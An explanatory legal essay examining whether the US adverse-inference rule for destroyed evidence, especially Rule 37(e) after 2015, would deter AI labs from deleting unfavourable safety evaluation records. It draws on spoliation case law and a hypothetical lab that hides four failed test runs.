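# Can the adverse-inference rule for destroyed evidence deter AI labs from deleting unfavourable safety evaluation records?

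## The inference, the 2015 rule and the records of a safety evaluation

Spoliation is the legal term for destroying, altering or failing to keep evidence relevant to a lawsuit that is under way or foreseeable. Courts in England and the United States have long responded to it by allowing an adverse inference, which means that the factfinder (the jury, or a judge sitting alone) may conclude that the missing evidence was unfavourable to the party that lost or destroyed it. A company that shreds a letter may then fare as badly as if the letter had been presented in court.

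AI labs, the companies that build large AI models, test how a model behaves before releasing it, and an opponent in a lawsuit might want to use the records as evidence. An evaluation run is one execution of such a test, with its settings, transcripts, scores and logs. A red-team result is the record of an attempt to make the model behave harmfully, and of what the model did. A lab that expects lawsuits might prefer to keep the reassuring records and discard the rest, a practice called selective deletion here. Whether the adverse inference deters this depends heavily on Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which govern civil suits in US federal trial courts. Since 2015, that rule has allowed the inference about lost electronic records only where the party that lost them meant to keep them from its opponent.

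### Where the inference comes from

Lawyers usually trace the adverse inference to *Armory v. Delamirie*, an English case of 1722. A chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith's shop to be valued. The goldsmith's apprentice removed the stones while pretending to weigh the piece, and the goldsmith offered the boy three halfpence. When the boy refused and asked for the jewel back, the apprentice handed him an empty socket. The boy sued, but the goldsmith never produced the stones, so members of the trade testified to the price of the finest jewel that would fit the socket. In the direction reprinted in the Legal Action Group's *Desert island judgments*, the Chief Justice told the jurors that unless the goldsmith produced the jewel and showed that it was not of the finest quality, they should "presume the strongest against him". The jurors awarded the boy the value of the finest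 jewel.

Judge Breyer (1982), in *Nation-wide Check Corporation, Inc. v. Forest Hills Distributors, Inc*, gave two reasons for drawing the inference. The first is that a party that knows a document matters to a lawsuit and destroys it anyway is more likely to have felt threatened by it than a party in the same position that keeps it, so the destruction is some evidence of what the document contained. The second is that the threat of the inference discourages parties from destroying evidence, and where the threat fails, the inference places the risk of a wrong judgment on the party that created the risk. Breyer thought the second reason already applied in 1722. By keeping the jewel, the goldsmith showed that it had value, but not that it was the best of its kind, so the instruction to assume the best must have been partly a punishment.

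The case before Breyer shows that the two reasons for the inference, evidence and deterrence, can differ greatly in strength. Nation-Wide sold money orders through a retailer, Forest Hills, which owed Nation-Wide about $71,000 when it handed its assets to assignees for the benefit of its creditors. To get ahead of the other creditors, Nation-Wide had to trace its money through a string of bank accounts. Ten days after Nation-Wide sued, one of the assignees, a lawyer, told a senior colleague that storing the retailer's business records cost money and asked whether to discard them. On the colleague's advice, he abandoned many of them to the landlord, including every cheque from 1974. The trial judge found no bad faith, only "knowing disregard" of the claim, but still inferred that the records would have traced the money. The appeal court agreed. Breyer conceded that the lawyer's act was perhaps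 weak evidence of what the records contained, but other evidence supported the same inference, and he allowed the trial judge to give the act more weight in order to deter other assignees. An AI lab with very large volumes of logs could offer the same excuse about storage costs.

A judge can put the inference to a jury in stronger or weaker terms. Scheindlin, then a federal trial judge in New York, and Orr, her former clerk, describe three grades in *The Adverse Inference Instruction After Revised Rule 37(e)* (2014). In the harshest, the judge tells the jury to accept certain facts as true. In the next, the jury must presume that the lost evidence was unfavourable unless the party that lost it rebuts the presumption. In the mildest, the jury may presume this but need not. Instructions of any grade are uncommon. Scheindlin and Orr cite a survey that found only 230 federal cases from 1987 through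 2009 with sanctions for violations in discovery, the pre-trial stage in which each side must hand over relevant evidence. By comparison, litigants filed 284,604 federal civil cases in 2013 alone. When judges did impose sanctions for lost electronic information, however, they chose the adverse inference 57 percent of the time.

### The split over negligence

Suppose a party loses evidence through carelessness. If the inference rests on a bad conscience, a court has no basis for drawing it, because careless people lose helpful documents as readily as damaging ones. If the inference exists to protect the opponent, the carelessness hardly matters, because the opponent is without the evidence whether or not the loss was deliberate. The federal courts of appeals, most of which cover a region called a circuit, divided roughly along these lines.

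The best-known decision in favour of the opponent is the Second Circuit's *Residential Funding Corporation v. DeGeorge Financial Corp*, from 2002. Two companies had accused each other of breaching a contract, and the relevant events took place in late 1998. Residential Funding promised e-mails from its backup tapes, then produced none from October to December of that year. It handed over the tapes three days before trial. Within four days of receiving them, DeGeorge's technicians had found 950,000 e-mails from November and December. The trial judge refused to give an adverse inference instruction because she found neither bad faith nor gross negligence. The jury awarded Residential Funding $96.4 million.

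The appeal judges set her refusal aside and sent the question back for a new hearing. They held that ordinary negligence could be enough, without a guilty purpose, because "each party should bear the risk of its own negligence". The party seeking the instruction still had to show that the other side had a duty to keep or produce the evidence, and that a reasonable factfinder could conclude the evidence would have supported its own case.

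The facts of the case were an odd fit for this principle, because Residential Funding had apparently destroyed nothing and had only produced the e-mails late. DeGeorge's technicians managed to print 4,000 of them, but only 30 were relevant to the request, and none appeared to damage Residential Funding. A jury that presumed those 30 were damaging would therefore have been wrong.

Other circuits required more than negligence, though commentators disagreed about which. Scheindlin and Orr count about half the circuits as requiring bad faith and the Second and D.C. Circuits as requiring only negligence. They put the First, Fourth and Sixth in between, requiring that a party acted knowingly or wilfully. *Rule 37(e)* (2015), a guide in the journal *Judicature*, lists the First, Second, Sixth and Ninth Circuits as having accepted negligence, and the D.C. Circuit as having done so in at least one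 situation. Since specialists classed the First and Sixth Circuits differently, a company's lawyers could hardly have been sure what standard they faced. The rule's drafters thought this uncertainty was expensive. In the Committee Note, their official commentary in the Federal Judicial Center's *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, they complained that litigants were spending too much on preservation because they feared severe sanctions.

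### Rule 37(e), step by step

The first public draft of the rule, in August 2013, would also have let a court use the inference without proof of bad faith where the loss had "irreparably deprived" the opponent of any meaningful chance to make its case. After 2,345 public comments the drafters removed this option, as Scheindlin and Orr recount, and limited the rule to electronic information. The new text took effect on 1 December 2015, by an order in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Amendments to Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* (2015). It does not appear likely to change soon, because the amendments proposed in August 2025, listed in the Advisory Committee on Civil Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026), do not include Rule 37.

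The rule sets out conditions for a court to consider in order, and a party that fails to satisfy the court on any of the early ones gets no remedy under it.

Rule 37(e) applies only to electronically stored information. Paper and physical objects remain under the older case law, which can be harsher. The *Judicature* guide cites *Silvestri v. General Motors*, in which the Fourth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a suit over an allegedly defective car because the plaintiff had destroyed the car, perhaps only negligently. Nearly everything a model evaluation produces is electronic, so in federal court it falls under Rule 37(e)'s stricter requirements for sanctions. State courts apply their own law.

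The rule also applies only if the party had a duty to preserve the information at the time of the loss. That duty comes from earlier case law, not from the rule itself, and requires a party to keep relevant evidence once litigation is pending or reasonably foreseeable. The rule does not cover earlier losses, so the date on which a lab's duty begins is important, and it is difficult to determine.

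The information must also have been lost because the party failed to take reasonable steps to keep it. This test is objective, and the drafters did not expect perfection. They say a careful party would not be responsible for losses caused by floods, failed cloud services or malicious software, and they tell courts to consider a party's resources and experience of litigation. The previous version of the rule, from 2006, protected parties whose systems erased information in routine, good-faith operation. Even then, according to the 2006 commentary in the e-Discovery Team's *Rule 37(e)*, a party could not let routine deletion continue in order to destroy specific information that it had to keep. It might have to intervene with a litigation hold, an internal instruction to stop deleting material that a lawsuit may need. Under the 2015 text, routine operation is one factor among several and no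 longer protects a party on its own.

The court must then ask whether the information can be restored or replaced through further discovery. If a backup or a third party supplies it, the drafters say, the court should take no further measures. The *Rule 37(e)* guide points out that a party may therefore delete files with the worst motives and still escape every measure in the rule because copies turn up elsewhere. A judge might punish the attempt under other powers, for instance if the party also gave a false answer in discovery, but presumably not with an adverse inference.

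The rule then divides into two branches. The first, Rule 37(e)(1), requires prejudice, meaning the loss has harmed the opponent's case. The court may then order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice". It may bar the party at fault from using certain evidence, or let both sides tell the jury about the loss. The drafters left the judge to decide who must prove prejudice, since it can be unfair to make a party prove the importance of a document it has never seen.

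The second branch, Rule 37(e)(2), requires the court to find intent to deprive, meaning that the party lost the information on purpose so that its opponent could not use it in the lawsuit. The court may then presume that the information was unfavourable to that party, or instruct the jury that it may or must presume so. It may also dismiss a plaintiff's suit or enter a default judgment against a defendant. The opponent does not have to prove prejudice separately, because the drafters reasoned that a party's intent to hide information already suggests that the information would have hurt its case. The finding of intent is also required when a judge decides the case without a jury. Even after finding intent, the court can do less, and the drafters advise against severe measures where the lost information was relatively unimportant or a milder remedy would suffice.

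This second branch ended the split. The drafters rejected *Residential Funding* by name, on evidentiary grounds. Negligence, even gross negligence, "does not logically support that inference", because the lost information might have favoured either side. They kept the inference for deliberate destruction, which they still wanted to discourage. The *Judicature* article *Amended Rule 37(e)* quotes the chair of the drafting subcommittee as saying that one aim was to "deter intentional failure to preserve" electronic information.

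Scheindlin and Orr thought this a mistake. In their view, the instruction is mainly meant to restore the balance of evidence between the parties, and a judge who wants to punish can order the payment of legal fees without distorting that balance. They hoped that judges might still give the mildest instruction, which tells jurors that they may infer the lost evidence was unfavourable, without any finding of intent. The Committee Note in the Federal Judicial Center text seems to rule this out, because it extends the intent requirement to any instruction that "directs or permits" the jury to make that inference from the loss. Without a finding of intent, the parties may still present evidence about the loss and the likely relevance of what is gone, and the judge may tell the jury to consider it along with everything else. Jurors who hear that a company deleted its failed tests may well draw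 an unfavourable inference on their own.

### What a safety evaluation leaves behind

When a lab tests how a chatbot answers people in distress, for example, an engineer writes a configuration that fixes the model version, the standing instructions it receives, the test messages and the number of repetitions. The model's replies go into a transcript. A human or another model grades each reply as a pass or a fail, often with an explanatory note. Software adds up the marks and may copy the totals to a spreadsheet or an internal web page. Colleagues discuss a surprising result in chat messages, and someone drafts a paragraph about it for the document the lab will publish. Later drafts may soften the paragraph or drop it.

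These records often sit in different systems, and each system may have its own retention schedule, a policy on how long to keep something before deleting it. Deleting a log therefore may not remove every trace of the run. A total may survive on the internal page after the transcripts are gone, or a message may mention four failures. But these traces are poor substitutes for the transcript, because a jury would probably care much more about what the model told a person who said they wanted to die than about a score showing that the reply failed.

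Copies held outside the lab are less complete. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how labs show unpublished material to outsiders. Anthropic shared "pre-existing internal materials" with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and answered its written and spoken questions about risk. Anthropic and OpenAI gave government testers at the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation non-public versions of the classifiers that help to block misuse. Outside testers like these produce their own records, which the lab cannot delete, but their work does not give them copies of the lab's earlier runs. A plaintiff who wanted the transcript of a particular internal test would usually depend on the lab having kept it.

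The public sees even less. When a lab releases a model, it commonly publishes a system card, a document that summarises the model's abilities, the tests the lab ran and the safeguards it applied. Charnock and colleagues say it is standard practice for developers to report scores on two well-known benchmarks of software and research work when they release a frontier model. But a score reveals much less than a set of transcripts, and even reformers do not ask labs to publish the transcripts. For models that labs use internally, Charnock and colleagues want much more disclosure than labs now offer, but they would give the public only high-level or redacted summaries and send the sensitive details to regulators and trusted third parties. There are decent reasons for this, including protecting trade secrets and not teaching attackers how to get around a safeguard. As a result, readers of a published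 pass rate usually cannot check how many runs it is based on.

Labs' published safety frameworks, their policies for managing severe risks, do little to fill the gap. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of these documents against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in AI and in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on the involvement of internal auditors, who might notice that a report included only 16 of a test's 20 runs. The scores measure only what companies promise, and a company may audit more than that. The frameworks also concentrate on categories such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, so they may well not cover a test of conversations with suicidal users.

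### An example: 20 runs, 4 failures

In this hypothetical case, a lab preparing to release a chatbot tests how it responds to users who express suicidal thoughts. The model passes 16 of 20 runs. Three weeks before release, the lab's storage system deletes the logs of the 4 failed runs because an employee had shortened the retention period for their folder. The other 16 logs, kept in a different folder, survive. In its published report, the lab states that the model passed 16 of 16 runs. After the release, a user comes to harm following conversations with the chatbot, and a lawsuit against the lab begins 14 months after the release.

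The lab observed a failure rate of 20 percent and published a rate of zero. If a model failed one run in five, and the runs were independent, the probability of it passing 16 in a row would be 0.8 to the power of 16, or slightly under 3 percent. A careful reader of "16 of 16" would therefore conclude that a failure rate as high as 20 percent was unlikely, even though the lab had observed that rate.

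If a federal court finds that a lab had a duty to keep its evaluation logs and failed to take reasonable steps to do so, the lab might still argue that the logs can be replaced, since it has the model and can run the test again. New runs would give a decent estimate of how often the model fails. But they would not reproduce the old transcripts, because a model's replies can vary from one run to the next, and they could not show what the lab's staff had in front of them before they approved the release. For a plaintiff trying to prove that the lab knew of the danger, the date on the log may matter as much as its contents. Surviving chat messages or grader notes from the time would be better replacements than a repeat of the test.

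If nothing adequate turns up, the plaintiff could ask for curative measures without proving anyone's intent. The drafters suggest, for example, that a court may exclude a particular item of evidence to make up for the loss of other evidence that might have contradicted it. Here, the judge could bar the lab from telling the jury that its model passed 16 of 16 runs. The judge could also let the plaintiff tell the jury about the 4 missing logs, if the plaintiff has learned that they existed.

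To get the adverse inference itself, the plaintiff would have to show why the employee shortened the retention period. The employee might have wanted to save on storage, comply with a privacy policy covering sensitive conversations, or hide the failures from a future opponent in court. The change in the folder's settings would look the same in each case.

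## Three views on whether the inference deters deletion

A lab whose motives are this hard to prove might not fear the adverse inference much. Lawyers have argued for decades about how much any company fears it. Some think it already deters deletion, while others think it is too weak, especially since 2015. A third group defends the intent requirement in Rule 37(e), even if it lets some guilty parties escape. People developed these views in general spoliation law, mostly with e-mails, business files and medical records in mind, so applying them to AI evaluation records is an extension.

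### The inference deters

Courts have relied on this view when plaintiffs asked them for further remedies. In *Cedars-Sinai Medical Center v. Superior Court* (1998), a malpractice plaintiff wanted to sue a hospital for allegedly destroying medical records to defeat his claim. The California Supreme Court refused, partly because it considered the existing remedies strong, as Anderson recounts in *The Spoils of War* (2021). Florida's Supreme Court came to a similar conclusion in *Martino v. Wal-Mart Stores* (2005), reversing two decades of precedent. According to The Florida Bar, it reasoned that sanctions, an adverse inference and a rebuttable presumption of negligence were enough to deter future spoliation by defendants. Anderson wants new claims against outsiders who destroy evidence, but she accepts that trial sanctions sufficiently deter the parties themselves. These judgments about incentives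 do not measure how often parties destroy evidence.

A lab's incentive to keep the transcript of a failed run comes largely from what jurors may imagine without it. The transcript might embarrass the lab, but it also limits what a plaintiff can say about the failure. It might show that the model gave a clumsy answer rather than a dangerous one, or that the test message was so contrived that no real user would send it. A lab that deletes the transcript loses these defences, and jurors who think it did so deliberately may imagine a worse failure than the one that occurred.

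As a trial judge in 2003, Scheindlin wrote that an adverse inference instruction "often ends litigation" because the party at fault can hardly overcome it. Scheindlin and Orr quote this passage and also cite the Texas Supreme Court's remark that the instruction can be "tantamount to a death-penalty sanction". They think such descriptions overlook the milder forms of the instruction. But even a mild form can matter. *The Ubiquitous Role of the Specific "Intent to Deprive" Requirement* (Allman, 2024) describes a case in which the jury was free to draw the inference or not, and the Eighth Circuit agreed that the inference, combined with other evidence, was enough for the jury to find the claims proved.

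Deleting records completely and secretly is also hard. A lab would have to find the copies in backups, spreadsheets and chat messages, and rely on everyone who knew about the runs to stay silent, including people who have since left for a competitor. The deletion itself may also leave evidence. In *Modern Remodeling v. Tripod Holdings*, another of Allman's cases, the court let jurors hear that someone had reset a laptop, and planned to let them decide whether that person meant to keep evidence from the other side. After a three-week trial, the jury returned a substantial verdict for the party that had complained about the laptop, although the other evidence may have mattered more.

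Finally, a gap in test results can itself arouse suspicion. In Product Liability Law and Strategy, lawyers describe a case against Unocal, an oil company, over benzene in its products. The few documents Unocal handed over indicated no more than 15 parts per million of benzene. The plaintiff's lawyers noticed that Unocal had produced almost no test data for many of the products and years in question, and they asked the court to intervene. The court ordered Unocal to produce all its test results, or to swear that it had no more and explain how it had searched.

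Economists have a more general version of this argument. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published one in 1981, in articles about sellers who know more than buyers about the quality of a product. The seller can stay silent but cannot lie, because buyers can check whatever it discloses. Disclosure costs nothing, and buyers know that the seller has the information. Under these conditions, the seller discloses everything, because buyers assume the worst if it stays silent.

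Suppose five labs each ran the same safety test 20 times, and their models failed zero, one, two, three and four runs respectively. The public knows that every lab ran the test and what the five results were, but not which lab got which. Each lab wants the public to think its model failed as rarely as possible.

If every lab stays silent, the public's best guess for each is the average, two failures. The labs with no failures and one failure would look better than that if they published, so they do. The public now knows that the silent labs had two, three or four failures and raises its guess to three, so the lab with two failures publishes as well. The guess for the remaining labs rises to 3.5, so the lab with three failures publishes. Only the lab with four failures is left, and the public can infer its result even if it stays silent.

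A jury could reason the same way about deleted logs. If the jurors know that a lab ran 20 tests and kept only 16 logs, they may conclude that the four missing logs recorded failures. The lab would then gain nothing by deleting them. In 1722, the Chief Justice told the jury to reason in much the same way about the missing jewel.

The argument depends on the audience knowing that the information exists. Suppose five more labs never ran the test, and their models would have failed two runs on average. If the public cannot tell these labs from the ones hiding a result, silence is much less damaging. The labs with three and four failures can stay silent among the five untested labs, and the public's best guess for all seven is about 2.4 failures. Similarly, readers who believe that a lab ran only 16 tests will see nothing missing from a report of "16 of 16". Supporters of the first view would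 reply that a plaintiff can use discovery to make the lab say under oath how many runs there were.

### The inference is too weak

In *Missing Evidence*, Nance (1991) considers it uncontroversial that parties to a lawsuit have a strong incentive to present only the evidence that helps them. He writes that people dispute whether the opponent's own investigations and discovery can make up for this. Charles Nesson, a Harvard law professor, gave a pessimistic answer the same year in *Incentives to Spoliate Evidence in Civil Litigation*.

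Nesson asked how the law looks to Oliver Wendell Holmes's "bad man", who has no conscience and cares only about the material consequences of what he does. According to Anderson's summary, the bad man would know that opponents discover spoliation only by luck, and that most cases settle before they do. He would also know that judges rarely act. *Evidence Tampering* (Sanchirico, 2004) quotes Nesson at length on this point. Nesson describes judges as extremely reluctant to expose violations of the discovery rules or to punish those that come to light, and says litigators learn from this that "the rules against spoliation will not be seriously enforced".

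Nesson thought many lawyers would give in to temptation, though he did not consider most of them bad men. He thought competition for clients would then push others to do the same. AI labs also compete, and a lab that keeps every failed run may look worse in court than a rival that quietly deletes its own.

Nesson wanted judges to enforce the existing rules more vigorously. He thought the rules were "more than adequate" and that judges were failing to use them. He wrote 24 years before Rule 37(e) took its present form, so his article is not a criticism of the intent requirement. But his point about detection still applies, because no penalty can deter much if companies expect never to face it.

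Nobody seems to know how common spoliation is. Several law review articles credit Nesson with a survey in which half of all litigators called it a frequent or regular problem. Sanchirico tried to trace the survey and found that Nesson had never conducted one. Nesson had cited an article by Deborah Rhode, who had cited an unpublished report by Steven Pepe under the name "S. Pepke". Pepe's questionnaire had asked about "unfair or inadequate disclosures", which could often mean only that lawyers disclosed as little as possible. In a separate 1979 study, Chicago litigators said that an opponent's lack of candour or bad faith had impeded discovery in an average of 14 percent of their cases, but that question also covered more than destroyed evidence. Nesson's case therefore rests mainly on incentives and on the impressions of people who work in the courts.

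Harsher penalties might not help much either. In a later article in the *New York University Law Review*, Sanchirico argues that sanctions are a relatively poor way to discourage people from hiding their offences, because they give an offender a reason to hide less evidence but also a reason to hide the rest more carefully. For example, a lab that feared a severe inference might stop deleting logs by hand and use a routine-looking storage setting to delete them instead. *Intentional Destruction of Evidence*, an article in the *Canadian Bar Review*, similarly argues that procedural remedies are often unavailable or insufficient to deter deliberate destruction, and that victims should be able to sue over the destruction itself.

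The 2015 rule arguably gave companies more reason to disguise deliberate deletion as carelessness. Previously, a company gained little by claiming to have been careless in the circuits where negligence could also bring the adverse inference. Under Rule 37(e), carelessness is a complete defence to that inference.

Scheindlin and Orr, whose main concern is fairness between the parties, give the example of a family injured on a roller coaster. The amusement park routinely photographed riders, and the photographs might have settled a dispute about the cause of the accident. When the family and the police asked for them two days later, the park had already deleted them. The judge refused sanctions, partly because the family could call eyewitnesses instead. Scheindlin and Orr object that a witness's memory is much weaker evidence than a photograph. An engineer's recollection of a chatbot's reply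 would be a similarly poor substitute for the transcript.

They base their solution on *Mali v. Federal Insurance*, a 2013 Second Circuit case about a burned barn. The owners said they had no photographs of its upper floor, but one of their own witnesses remembered seeing one. The trial judge told the jurors that they could, but need not, infer that the photograph was unfavourable to the owners. They first had to find that it existed, that only the owners had it, and that the owners had not satisfactorily explained its absence. The Second Circuit did not treat the instruction as a sanction, because the judge had left every question of fact to the jury, so no finding of fault was necessary.

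Scheindlin and Orr turn this approach into a proposed rule of evidence, which they offer mainly to stimulate discussion. It works as follows:

- The party asking for the instruction must show that its opponent probably lost or destroyed relevant evidence that was within the opponent's control and that it had a duty to preserve.
- The opponent can rebut this by showing that the evidence would not have helped the other side, or that a satisfactory replacement is available.
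- If the opponent can show neither, but can show that it lost the evidence without fault, then the party asking for the instruction must prove that the loss harmed its case.
- If that party meets its burden, the jury decides how the evidence was lost and what it probably contained. The judge can keep the matter from the jury only if the risk of unfair prejudice to the opponent substantially outweighs the benefit of the instruction.

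The instruction would let jurors draw whatever inference they think the circumstances justify and give it whatever weight they like. It would not itself imply that anyone had done wrong.

This would make a large difference in the hypothetical case of the 20 runs. If the lab had a duty to keep the logs, it would have to show either that it could replace the 4 missing ones or that they would not have helped the plaintiff, which is difficult when they recorded failures. If it could show neither, and could not show that it was free of fault, the question would probably go to the jury. The plaintiff would not need to prove why the employee had shortened the retention period.

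Scheindlin and Orr's proposal would probably deter some deletion, because a lab could no longer escape by claiming it was careless. But deterrence is not its purpose, and they add that jurors must not use lost evidence to punish anyone without proof of intent to deprive.

### The intent requirement is right

Defenders of Rule 37(e) start from the drafters' point that a careless loss is little evidence of what the lost records contained. Suppose a lab has 20 logs, 4 of which record failures, and a storage fault wipes 4 logs at random. On average, fewer than one of the lost logs would record a failure. The chance that the fault wiped exactly the 4 failures is 1 in 4,845, so a jury that presumed that all the missing logs recorded failures would nearly always be wrong. The same presumption would probably be right if an employee chose which 4 logs to delete in order to hide them from a future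 plaintiff.

The wording of the requirement came from the Sedona Conference, a legal research institute whose working groups draft guidance on electronic evidence. The drafters had first proposed to allow the inference where a party's conduct was "willful or in bad faith" and caused substantial prejudice. They had also proposed the exception for irreparable losses, which they later dropped. According to Allman, a former corporate general counsel who once chaired the relevant Sedona group, its steering committee suggested requiring a "specific intent" to deprive the opponent of evidence instead, both for sanctions and for any curative measure that amounted to one. The drafting subcommittee endorsed the approach after its last public hearing, in February 2014. General Electric wrote to the drafters that Sedona's wording "accurately captures the critical concept". The argument is not wrong just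 because large companies had an interest in the outcome, which they did because they hold a lot of data and can lose it in many ways.

Allman explains that willfulness alone would not be enough to support the inference, because the reason for the destruction matters. An engineer who clears a full disk deletes the files deliberately, but this does not show that the files were damaging. Without a motive to hide something, Allman writes, the "backbone" of the logic behind the inference is missing.

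He also worries that jurors may overreact to negligence. The Texas Supreme Court has expressed a similar fear that jurors who hear about lost evidence will decide the case on the parties' conduct in the litigation rather than on the facts. In a case about a user's death, for instance, a jury might be so angry about 4 lost logs that it pays little attention to whether the chatbot contributed to the death. Scheindlin and Orr think this fear is somewhat overblown, because juries weigh competing stories and judge people's intentions all the time.

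If a company could face the inference after any careless loss, its safest policy would be to keep almost everything, which is expensive. The drafters believed that electronic information differs from paper because systems constantly delete or modify it, often without anyone deciding that they should. An industry expert told them to expect 26 billion devices on the internet within six years. *Reconsidering Spoliation Doctrine Through the Lens of Tort Law*, which predates the current rule, says that parties were already keeping too much electronic data, at "staggering financial costs". It attributes this to legal uncertainty. That would be a reason for a clearer rule, but not necessarily for one that requires intent.

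Scheindlin and Orr doubt that companies had much to fear. They cite a 2004 survey of federal cases that found no judge who had punished a party for routinely recycling backup tapes when the party neither knew nor should have known that it had to keep them. They also point out that storage capacity has grown along with the volume of data. A company might still spend too much on storage if its lawyers are nervous enough.

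Sanchirico, writing before this rule, offers a broader defence of lenient rules. He argues that most scholars judge spoliation law by whether trials arrive at the truth. He would instead judge it by whether it improves how people behave outside court, which here means whether the lab makes a safer chatbot. Tougher rules make lawsuits worse for companies that would still destroy evidence, which gives those companies more reason to avoid causing harm. But as enforcement increases, fewer companies still find destruction worthwhile, so each further increase achieves less. Disputes about lost evidence also use up time and money. Sanchirico cites a 23-day hearing, with 3,000 pages of transcript, on whether a party had known that the documents it destroyed were relevant. A moderate level of enforcement might therefore be about right.

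A supporter of the intent requirement could also argue that AI labs might test less without it. An engineer might try fifty versions of a test on a new model in an afternoon, most of them badly designed, to see whether anything looks worrying. If a court could hold every lost log against the lab, each run would carry a small legal risk that the lab could avoid by skipping it. The lab would presumably still run the tests it meant to publish, but it might cut back on informal exploration, which can reveal problems that nobody thought to include in a formal test. How much liability discourages testing is an empirical question.

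### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement matters only if the lab had a duty to keep its logs. Sockwell (2014) observed in *Deterring Discovery-Driven Data Deletion* that, under the previous rule, defendants were free to delete nearly any data when they did not anticipate litigation. The current rule does not cover such deletions either. Sanchirico thinks early deletion may be less of a problem than it seems, because a manufacturer can rarely predict which records will hurt it in a lawsuit years later, and so has little to gain by destroying them in advance. A lab might find the prediction easier, since a plaintiff would plainly want a record of a chatbot's dangerous reply to a suicidal user.

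The views also differ on whether a plaintiff can prove why a lab deleted something. If plaintiffs hardly ever can, the second view looks much stronger than the third. Allman is fairly optimistic that they can, noting that courts can infer intent from circumstances such as the timing and method of a deletion and the reason some evidence survived. Some judges also leave the question of intent to the jury. Under this approach, a lab that kept records of 16 passes and lost records of 4 failures would need to explain the difference, provided the plaintiff found out about the failures.

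Even a lab that expects to face the inference may prefer that to producing the record. Supporters of the first view assume that jurors will imagine something at least as bad as the truth, but a lab with a very damaging transcript might reasonably bet that jurors will imagine something milder, particularly if it also expects to settle before trial.

A different problem is that labs have substitutes for deletion. According to Sanchirico, critics of spoliation law complain that rules aimed at current or imminent lawsuits merely push companies to manage their evidence earlier. A lab could adopt a short retention schedule, put its lawyers in charge of sensitive tests, or decide not to run them. A stronger inference might make these options more attractive without preserving any more logs.

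There may also be better tools than the inference. Nance (2010), in *Adverse Inference About Adverse Inferences*, argues that judges should manage the preservation of evidence themselves rather than rely on juries to draw inferences. They could order a party to pay money, or treat a disputed issue as settled against it. A regulator could go further and require labs to keep their evaluation logs whether or not anyone is likely to sue. Plaintiffs would then depend much less on what a jury inferred from missing logs.

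## When a lab is bound to keep its evaluation records

Unless a regulator imposes such a requirement, a plaintiff who wants a remedy under Rule 37(e) must show that the lab's duty to preserve began before the deletion. This is hard to show because labs test a model before release, when nobody has used it or has a claim. In the 20-run example, the deletion came nearly 15 months before the lawsuit. If the lab had no duty to keep the logs then, the judge would have no reason under the rule to ask why the employee shortened the retention period.

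### The test of reasonable foreseeability

Courts judge foreseeability objectively, by asking whether a reasonable party in the same position would have foreseen a suit, so a lab cannot escape the duty by saying that it never considered one. In *Micron Technology v. Rambus* (2011), the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, held that neither a "distant possibility" of a suit nor the mere existence of a potential claim starts the duty, but that the suit need not be imminent. The court reasoned that a company should not be free to destroy documents just because some obstacles to a suit remain, if it reasonably expects to overcome them.

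Rambus owned patents on computer memory and planned to demand licence fees from chip makers. In February 1998 a lawyer warned its head of intellectual property, Joel Karp, that the royalties he had in mind would lead to a lawsuit rather than a licensing programme. Karp said the company needed to get "battle-ready". The lawyer also advised a document retention policy, which Karp later presented to employees on slides headed "BEFORE LITIGATION". The policy was supposed to destroy every document past a certain age, but Karp told employees to look for helpful ones to keep. Rambus erased all but one of its 1,269 backup tapes of e-mail. In August 1999 it held a "shredding party" and destroyed at least 9,000 pounds of documents. It issued a litigation hold that December and sued the first chip maker in January 2000.

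Two trial judges disagreed about when Rambus could foresee litigation. A judge in California found that Rambus did not seriously contemplate it until November 1999, when talks with the first chip maker failed, so the shredding was a legitimate business decision. A judge in Delaware found that Rambus could foresee litigation by December 1998 at the latest, which made the shredding party spoliation. The Federal Circuit upheld the Delaware judge on this point, though it faulted her for not fully explaining her finding of bad faith. On the same day, in *Hynix v. Rambus* (2011), it set aside the California judgment because the judge had used too narrow a standard. The two judges chose dates almost a year apart on much the same evidence, so a lab's lawyers can hardly be sure when a court would decide that litigation became foreseeable.

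Some of the Federal Circuit's reasoning would help an AI lab. Rambus could foresee litigation more easily than the companies it meant to accuse, because it would decide whether to sue. A lab is normally the accused party. The judges also accepted that most companies adopt retention policies for harmless reasons, because litigation is "an ever-present possibility in American life". A court is relatively unlikely to find spoliation if a company has long destroyed documents on a regular schedule for general business reasons, even if those reasons include a general concern about lawsuits. A general expectation of being sued is therefore not enough to start the duty to preserve records.

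Courts can deal more easily with specific events. *Rule 37(e)*, Gregory Joseph's guide in *Judicature*, cites a case about a fall in a supermarket. Ten days after the accident, the store learned that the injured customer had hired a lawyer, and the court held that the store should have kept its video. The Federal Circuit discusses a case against Motel 6 in which the company had no reason to suspect a suit until, at the earliest, a lawyer sent a demand letter. But events like these come after somebody has been hurt. A plaintiff who wants logs from before a model's release needs an earlier trigger, and the most promising one is a history of similar lawsuits.

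### Product makers and known harms

Drug and medical device companies have faced this question repeatedly. Like AI labs, they test products before selling them and may then face thousands of claims about the same injury.

The decision most helpful to labs concerns Abilify, an antipsychotic drug that some patients blamed for compulsive gambling. The manufacturer had deleted its e-mails from 2002 to 2006 under a 60-day retention policy. The first patient sued in 2016. According to Yeary (2018), who writes from the defence side, the plaintiffs argued that the company should have expected litigation more than a decade earlier, citing scientific articles, adverse events in clinical trials and lawsuits over other drugs in the same broad class. A federal magistrate judge in Florida found this evidence insufficient and decided that the company should have expected litigation in 2014 at the earliest,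 when the plaintiffs' lawyers first threatened to sue. He wrote that the plaintiffs' theory would require every drug manufacturer to preserve all of its documents.

The ruling on clinical trials is particularly relevant because trials are the drug industry's version of pre-release testing. If adverse events in a trial did not put the manufacturer on notice of a lawsuit, 4 failed runs might not put a lab on notice either. But the early articles in the Abilify case were about other drugs, and the parties disputed whether they revealed the gambling risk. A lab that writes test messages from an imaginary suicidal user, by contrast, already knows which harm it is looking for.

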